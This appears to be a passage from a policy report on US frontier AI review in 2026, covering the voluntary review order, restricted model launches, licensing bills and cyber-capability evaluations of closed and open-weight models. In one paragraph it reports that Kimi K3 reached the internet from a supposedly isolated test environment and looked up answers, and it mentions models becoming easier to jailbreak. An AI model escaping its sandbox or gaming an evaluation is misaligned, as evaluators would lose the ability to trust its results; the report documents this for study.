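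In that letter, Lutnick took a more workable approach by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so nobody had to check individual passports. This is practical for a restricted model whose developer already knows its partners, but nobody could draw up a list of approved organisations for a product on general sale, and Fable 5 remained unavailable until Commerce dropped the licence requirement altogether.

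## GPT-5.6 and the voluntary federal review of new models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary federal review of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although officials had not yet finished writing the rules of the review.

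### What Trump signed

Trump was due to sign a stricter version of the order at a ceremony with technology executives on 21 May, but he rejected the draft hours beforehand, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. He reportedly did so after David Sacks raised concerns. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, longer than the 63 days between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its release of Mythos 5. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) recalls that the loudest complaint was about losing ground to China, but she thinks the worry that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement was more revealing. Trump signed the order in private twelve days after the planned ceremony, with the period cut to 30 days.

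Section 2 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which covers defence, gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening their own systems. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including the strongest models "where appropriate". Anthropic's first list of partners left out defenders of this kind.

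Section 3 covers the review, which officials had until 1 August to set up. Section 3(a) required them to develop a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and similar work, and to choose the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Only cyber ability counts, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the review. Tillipman points out that the director can designate a model without a request from its developer, and that developers have no right to see the assessment.

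Section 3(b) describes what developers may do voluntarily. They can ask whether a model they are still building is covered. They can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", and they can work with officials to choose those partners.

Just Security pointed out that the order's 30-day period concerns release to trusted partners, although news reports such as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) often describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer finishes a model on 1 March and gives it to the government that day, trusted partners can have it by 31 March, but no clause covers when the public gets it. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' early access lasts. A developer and the government could agree to limit a model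 to trusted partners indefinitely, although a company that depends on sales would rarely want to.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any power that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. Section 5 also rules out lawsuits based on the order, so a company that officials treat unfairly needs another legal ground to sue.

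The government was already testing unreleased models before Trump's order. CAISI and its predecessor had worked under public agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, Tillipman reports. The order gave the government a say over who gets a model early, and gave the main decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian standards office. A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they set up the new system.

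### OpenAI's limited launch

Within days, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to covered models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". The first test of OpenAI's promise came before the end of the month.

On 25 June the press learned that GPT-5.6 would not launch normally. *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* (Washenko, 2026) summed up the news as "So much for voluntary review". OpenAI announced the model the next day. It said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was starting with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. Altman called this bad news, since the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the default.

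Accounts differ on who chose the customers. Press reports described officials approving them one by one, whereas OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". If OpenAI's account is right, the company picked the customers and sent the government the list. By July, officials were reportedly choosing early users themselves. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the selection criteria remained unpublished.

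AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that the limited return of Mythos 5 came hours later. So by that Friday evening, the two leading American developers could offer their strongest models only to customers the administration had approved.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch", a phrase the Center for American Progress quotes as evidence of a licence. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to the public. The model had been restricted for 12 days, from preview to green light, compared with 18 days for Anthropic's models under the export order.

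The 30 days in Trump's order cover the period before trusted partners receive a model, so comparing them with OpenAI's twelve-day wait is misleading. OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6, and the company was waiting for permission to sell it to everyone else. The order sets no procedure or time limit for that step. Officials do not appear to have published what they tested during the wait or whether they asked for changes, so it is impossible to judge what the delay achieved.

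OpenAI had an obvious reason to be cautious, because according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Commerce had acted against Anthropic after a request to pause its release failed. OpenAI's own policy views may also explain its cooperation. On the day Trump signed the order, the company published a nine-page paper on governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that it would push for mandatory evaluation of advanced systems. A company that wants mandatory testing gives up less by cooperating with a voluntary version, even if it dislikes a particular delay.

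### A framework that few people have read

Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, as CBS News confirmed in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But on 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

The administration discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The article also cites a Politico report that the framework covers only the top products of American developers. If so, an equally capable Chinese model could reach American users without review. In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*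 (Stan, 2026) found that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of its preview, so the largest companies knew rules that their smaller competitors did not.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed what outsiders did not know. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) could not establish which models the framework covers or who may read it. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

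It is also unclear which companies take part. The NSA's deputy director declined to name them in August, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The access described in that title would extend well beyond the top American products that Politico's sources described.

Semafor's columnist defended the secrecy. He argued that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start. Early access to a model could help with offensive cyber operations as well as defence, and a government would want to keep that private. His argument suggests that the review is partly a way for the government to use new models before others do. Just Security observed that the order does not state what the 30 days are for.

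De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, but she disputes that the criteria have to be secret. For decades the US government has published the thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The AI Diffusion Rule followed this pattern with a published computing threshold. De Mooy wants a similar public screen for the new review, based on computing power or named abilities. Tillipman would also keep the test questions secret, since developers would otherwise train their models to pass. She would have CAISI publish the method, let accredited outside assessors do much of the testing, and put the NSA's knowledge of threats in a classified annex.

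Their proposals answer most of the arguments for keeping the framework secret. Publishing it would do little harm if it contains little, and the government can withhold any part that concerns intelligence operations.

Secrecy also affects allies. In September, the administration reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until an American review was complete. If American officials use their full 30 days and the developer releases the model to partners on day 31, British testers have no time to find faults before that release. In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

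### The autumn releases and the accord

After GPT-5.6, American developers released several stronger models, but the government's role in those releases is much less clear. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, while OpenAI limited a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

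Two weeks later OpenAI made GPT-6.2 generally available. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* describes its cyber capabilities as comparable to those OpenAI had just restricted, and warns banks to assume that attackers now have the same tools as defenders. That may overstate the danger, because the public version has safeguards. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale, and says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. But it also had to adjust what the models refuse after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

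Officials do not appear to have said how they reviewed any of these models. They may have cleared GPT-6.2 privately, seen it and raised no objection, or not examined it closely. The government publicly delayed a weaker model in June, but by November a stronger one could go from restricted to open sale in two weeks, so the review had become either faster and less public or less strict.

On 29 September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement when Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business) signed an accord on what he calls superintelligence. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists the accord's four promises. Each company will build internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and give an internal team the power to enforce those controls. An outside auditor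 will check the controls and the team, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the work.

None of these promises requires government approval before a release. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes this approach because companies choose their own auditors and don't need a licence. It adds that the promises might still have legal force, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks a public commitment. Its main complaint is that the document does not cover when or on what grounds the government may intervene, which Anthropic and OpenAI needed to know in June.

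In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and set deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee meet by then. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and publish a timetable for controls in critical areas such as cyber and biological security, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança*.

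According to the White House, the companies agreed to these deadlines, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the task force set the deadline for hiring auditors. Accounts of GPT-5.6 differ in the same way about who decided.

### Can a voluntary review be a licence?

The executive order does not legally create a licensing requirement, because it doesn't require companies to get permission before releasing a model or penalise them for releasing one without it. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a licensing requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried.

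The Center for American Progress argues that the administration is in practice licensing models, whatever officials call it, because it now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The think tank concedes that no single step created this system, but argues that the steps from the June export order to the July green light together did.

The government's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 was also the first evidence that the policy applied to more than one company. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, had wondered since 12 June whether the government was singling out Anthropic, and concluded from the request that it was not. Other developers could compare Anthropic's overnight loss of two products with the 12-day delay for OpenAI, which did as officials asked.

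Tillipman, writing before the GPT-5.6 request, expected the compulsion to come from government purchasing. An agency buying an AI system might first give a higher rating to bidders whose model has gone through the federal review. Participation would still be voluntary, but bidders who stayed out would be at a disadvantage. The agency could later make participation a condition of bidding. FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, developed in much this way. It began as guidance from the White House budget office, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and was later written into law.

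Agencies would have good reason to rely on the review, because few of them can test a frontier model themselves and no official wants to be responsible for buying a model that causes a disaster. The pressure would also reach developers without federal contracts, because contractors that build products on their models have to meet the government's terms and would demand the same terms from them. The leading developers had just watched the Pentagon try to exclude Anthropic, and they all want more federal business.

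This mechanism is plausible, but it was a prediction, and the GPT-5.6 case did not depend on any contract clause. It is also slow, because an agency adds conditions through its next purchase, whereas OpenAI had to respond to a request on the eve of a launch.

Just Security doubts that the companies are merely victims. The order directs officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group, so the leading firms help write the rules for who counts as a trusted partner. If the firms welcome that role, their participation may in fact be voluntary. Smaller developers and would-be customers who are left out have no choice. The law firm A&O Shearman soon advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

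The administration denies that it approves releases. It can cite section 3(c), the absence of any penalty in the order and OpenAI's public agreement. JURIST reports that the White House contrasts its policy with Biden's "top-down" approach and says it works "hand-in-hand with American industry". *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet issued with the order, lists the purposes as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States in the lead. BGR thinks people may reasonably disagree about the 30-day period but calls a voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

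There is a reasonable case that some such review is necessary. Several models can now attack computer networks, and the government would be negligent if it first learned of a new one from the press. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that states will inevitably take more control of a technology this dangerous, and that some of that control is justified. He describes the American moves so far as "innocuous lab decisions and mad executive scrambles" made without malice. But he worries that these improvised measures will leave frontier AI under the control of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees.

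Some critics consider the order too weak. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, objected that it still lets companies release powerful models. The order does allow this, since a developer that ignores the review breaks none of its rules. To stop such a release, the government would have to use something like the June export order, whose legal basis is doubtful.

In practice, the review worked as a licensing requirement for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had a finished product and a launch plan, postponed the launch at officials' request, and went ahead once they agreed. There is too little evidence to conclude the same about the autumn models, and GPT-6.2 may be a counterexample. Lawyers are already telling clients to plan for the review. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider building a government access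 period of up to 30 days into their release schedules. A company that follows this advice will delay its release even if nobody threatens it.

A licence would in some ways protect developers better than voluntary review, because courts would expect the safeguards that Mark and Scher described, such as clear standards and judicial review. In June, OpenAI had no published standard to check GPT-5.6 against and no formal refusal to challenge in court.

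### Bills that would put the power into law

By early December 2026, Congress had several proposals to consider. In August the Center for American Progress named two early attempts, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. De Mooy mentions two narrower bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department report serious incidents to congressional leaders.

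The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began as a joint effort by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Trahan released a new version in November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version sets a federal minimum and covers the risk of AI systems that improve themselves. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

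In December, Hashim and colleagues considered three bills serious. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act was not among them.

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | Revised, without its original Republican partner |
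| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need | Newly introduced |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block a release | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the system critics say already exists. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The main difference is that developers would know they needed approval and which law required it. The SAFE AI Act would go further by covering models that companies use only internally and by letting CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow.

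No bill has passed, and any that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their majorities will let them hold the hearings that the Center for American Progress asked for, but to override a presidential veto they would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

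The SAFE AI Act also has a timing problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the secretary would have clear legal power to stop a release, but much of the system meant to guide the use of that power would not be in force until September 2028.

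## How long a withheld capability stays exclusive: Mythos Preview to Kimi K3

UK AISI has tested many models on the same simulated network attack, so its results can show how long one ability of Claude Mythos Preview stayed exclusive. In April 2026, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public, became the first model to complete the attack. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it too. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, and its developer, Moonshot AI, then published the weights for anyone to download.

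### The 32-step attack

AISI's simulation, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI usually allows ten attempts.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed six out of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 completed three.

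GPT-5.5 therefore matched the first Mythos Preview version on complete runs of the range, and OpenAI had put it on general sale within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. On this measure, the capability stayed exclusive to a withheld model for less than two months. But the range does not measure everything, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that while GPT-5.5 came close to an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the April version was much better at developing exploits (working attacks on particular software flaws).

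### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the British and American testers' findings on 23 July, before the weights were out. The testers could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

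| Model | Who could use it | Attempts completed | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Public, hosted | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested (April) | Selected organisations | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Open-weight | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open-weight from late July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Strongest American models by July | Public, hosted | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

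Kimi K3's lag behind Mythos Preview depends on which column of the table one uses. Its single complete run came about a hundred days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But by average steps, it was level with Opus 4.6, a model five months older, and well short of Mythos Preview. The average is also imperfect because the steps are not equal units of work, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out.

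Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would complete at most one of ten attempts in about 15 per cent of such tests, so K3 may be no worse at the range than GPT-5.5 was. Luck is unlikely to explain K3's gap to the strongest models, because a model with a true success rate of 65 per cent would do as badly as K3 only about once in 2,000 tests.

K3 was much further behind in exploit development. The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs. They gave the model each known flaw and measured how far it got towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. But K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

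K3 could therefore sometimes link weaknesses that AISI had planted in a small network, but it could not build a complete attack on well-defended software, which was largely what Mythos Preview was known for. A government that looked only at the range would conclude that the restricted ability was no longer exclusive by July, but looking only at ExploitBench would lead it to the opposite conclusion.

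The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers would still face them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 could therefore be more useful to someone who cannot get past the American safeguards, even though it is less capable.

These results don't apply directly to a well-defended company, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and first gave it access to the network.

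Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that in a later test of defensive skills by Frontier Security, an American research firm, K3 found that its supposedly isolated environment could still reach the internet and looked up the answers. This is another reason to treat test scores with care, though there is no sign that K3 did the same in the joint assessment.

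### Later open-weight models

The Israeli firm A Security tested models in November on specially built web applications with 14 planted flaws each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent, the same as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best closed model in the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek cost $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, against $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. The costs cover only part of a full scan, and the test included no Anthropic model.

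The testing company Vals compared DeepSeek with OpenAI's Daybreak, a model only trusted partners can use, in two simulated network tests. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that DeepSeek completed 73 per cent of tasks on average and Daybreak completed 81 per cent. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek, compared with $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, thinks the low price gives defenders a strong reason to use open models. The Geek adds that limiting access to closed models may achieve less than their developers expected.

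These tests are closer to The Last Ones than to ExploitBench, because the models worked on networks and applications built for testing. They support the view that open-weight models have caught up on much routine attack work, but they don't show that an open-weight model can now build the browser exploits that K3 could not.

Moonshot has also held back some ability. It said in October, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, that it had removed cyber material from the training data because it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking. On Moonshot's own test, the model scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a version without the change, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The new model still beat K3, and nobody outside the company has verified the scores. If other open-weight developers also remove such material, the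 measured lag could grow even though they are no less able to catch up.

The closed models have also improved. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models, again with safeguards off, had completed a much harder simulation in every finished run. The simulated network had stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run.

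Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits of that result. No human or AI team responded to the attack, AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI has not reported a result for an open-weight model on this simulation. When one completes it, the date will give a second measurement of how long such an ability stays exclusive.

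### Catching up by distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a memo to the House committee on China, but gave no comparable count. Anthropic later also accused Alibaba's Qwen team, and on 10 June wrote to the Senate Banking Committee about distillation.

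The American government took up the complaint. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from American models and of training K3 on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China. Moonshot had not responded when Business Standard reported the accusations in August. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the government to consider restricting the release of open models built by unauthorised distillation. Such a rule would be easier to enforce against American companies that host the model than against Moonshot, and it would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

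DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 contains some of the best evidence on how much a model can gain from training on another's answers. DeepSeek trained the same mid-sized model in two ways. Trial and error brought it to 47 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, while training on R1's answers brought it to about 73 per cent. So copying can transfer a lot of capability, at least to a model much smaller than the one it copies. But DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of R1's reasoning, whereas leading American developers usually hide their models' reasoning from customers.

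Anthropic attributed 87 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek's models are among the strongest open-weight models in the cyber tests. These counts don't suggest that the number of copied answers determines which developer does best, but they cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and DeepSeek may have obtained more elsewhere. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making copying seem important, because investors may see a rival that advanced by copying as less of a technical threat, and governments may see more reason to act.

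Kimi K3 offers indirect evidence about withheld models. Only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview until June. Fable 5, its filtered successor, was on sale for less than three weeks in total before K3's launch. Moonshot therefore had little chance to learn from either, although it could have used GPT-5.5 and older Claude models throughout.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so weak at exploits. If the public American models refuse to write exploits, a model trained on their answers would learn a lot about programming but little about complete attacks. In that case, filters and restricted access protected the most dangerous part of the capability even though K3 acquired the rest. But K3 would be expected to get the same scores if Moonshot had less computing power for difficult cyber training, or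 chose not to use it that way. GLM-5.2 also achieved no complete exploits, which fits any of these explanations.

### Leaks and stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights also gets the capabilities that the public version's filters block. The known leaks so far have involved models developers had already shared. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of an older model.

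Insiders have also taken the knowledge needed to build models. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. There appears to be no public case of a foreign state stealing the weights of a leading closed model, though a state that did so would have good reason to hide it. The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview in April reportedly gained access to the hosted model, not its weights.

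In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed five security levels for model weights. Level 1 defences should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals who make a modest effort, and level 3 criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 their top-priority operations. The researchers thought no company could yet reach level 5 and that reaching it would require government help.

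This matters for withholding because the rival Washington worries about most is a state. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. A model withheld from every customer can therefore still be exposed to the attackers in RAND's top two levels. Restricting access helps a little, since fewer organisations have accounts and there may be fewer copies of the weights, but the servers still need protection.

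No one needs to steal a model whose developer publishes its weights. As Khawam argues, export controls can then work only at other points, such as the supply of chips.

### Catching up independently

A rival can also train a model of equal ability without copying anything. Researchers usually estimate the lag by counting the months between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it in tests.

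AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short cyber tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months. AISI warned that the newer figures did not predict whether open-weight models would also reproduce the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

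Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a more recent estimate for GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines results from several cyber tests into one index, while AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data on general ability.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests of 2025 models | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 10 months |
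| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, trends report | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 to 8 months |

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models of all kinds had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI reports the gap in scores instead of months. A gain of 400 points on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solved half the tasks would then solve about 91 per cent. Chinese models were still behind on this scale in July, but both countries' scores were rising. Eight months earlier, CAISI had found Moonshot's previous leading model, Kimi K2 Thinking, only modestly better than an older DeepSeek model, particularly in cyber.

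These estimates measure how far behind rivals were after all their copying, hiring and independent work, without separating the effects of the three. They also count from a model's release or announcement, although its developer may have been using it for months before then.

Chips affect independent development more than any restriction on finished models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. The United States and China have most of the computing power for such work, so China is the only rival likely to soon match a withheld American model independently. Chinese developers have about a fifth of America's computing power, so they can run fewer experiments and have less capacity left to serve customers.

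Observers disagree about how much the chip controls slow Chinese developers. Gomes cites DeepSeek R1, which appeared in January 2025 despite American restrictions, as evidence that controls alone cannot stop highly capable models. If Kratsios is right that Moonshot used barred Nvidia chips, K3 is weaker evidence for this view, because it would show that the controls failed to keep the chips from Moonshot, not that Chinese developers can manage without American hardware. The controls may have contributed to the lag in either case, since smuggled chips cost more and arrive late.

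Models that match an earlier model's capability are also cheaper to run. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the original ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold in two years. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far.

### How much delay withholding can buy

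Suppose a share *s* of a rival's progress depends on access to a model, and the model's developer withholds it for *W* months. In that time the rival makes only (1 − *s*) × *W* months of its usual progress, so it falls behind by *s* × *W* months. If a quarter of its progress depends on access and the model is withheld for one month, the delay is about a week. If three-quarters depends on access and the model is withheld for six months, the delay is four and a half months.

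Nobody knows the true value of *s*, so the table applies both values to the American restrictions of 2026.

| Restriction | Length | Delay if *s* = 0.25 | Delay if *s* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, limited preview | 12 days | 3 days | 9 days |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, export order | 18 days | 4.5 days | 13.5 days |
| Mythos Preview, until the release of Fable 5 | 63 days | 16 days | 47 days |

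The real delays were probably shorter, because the formula assumes that the rival has no substitute. While Mythos Preview was restricted, a rival could still learn from GPT-5.5's answers. During the order against Fable 5, it could use GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. A government that wants the full delay would have to restrict every comparable model at once, including those of foreign companies.

Withholding a model for longer helps only until the rival reaches the same ability on its own. If a rival would need four months with access, it needs 4 ÷ (1 − *s*) months without it. At *s* = 0.25 that is about five months and ten days, so even permanent withholding gains about 40 days. At *s* = 0.75 it is sixteen months, a gain of a year. The case for long restrictions therefore depends heavily on *s*, the number with the least evidence.

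The formula would understate the delay if the withheld model were good at AI research. A rival with access could use the model to speed up all its later work, so losing access would set it back further each month. The formula also would not apply after a theft, because a rival with the weights no longer needs access.

The two short restrictions are small compared with the measured lag of four to seven months. The longest delay the table gives for either is 13.5 days, about 11 per cent of a four-month lag. The 47-day restriction of Mythos Preview might have mattered more, but it is still shorter than the three-month spread in AISI's estimate. Nobody could detect the effect of these restrictions in the published lag figures, so the evidence does not support claiming either that they kept China behind or that they failed to.

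Withholding a model reliably keeps its capabilities from people who can only rent models. In April, a criminal who could pay for access to a model but not train one could not use Mythos Preview, whatever Moonshot was doing. That protection weakened for network attacks once GPT-5.5 went on sale, although OpenAI could still monitor and ban users, and it weakened further with K3, whose users nobody can ban. It lasted longer for exploit development, since the best open-weight model still could not produce a complete browser attack in July. Withholding a model cannot prevent a well-funded developer from training its own, and can slow that developer only to the extent that it was learning from the withheld model.

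AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. If open-source maintainers kept up their pace from May to November, in five months they would fix roughly 490 of the flaws Anthropic reported, about a ninth of the November backlog.

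## The American policy of spreading its models abroad

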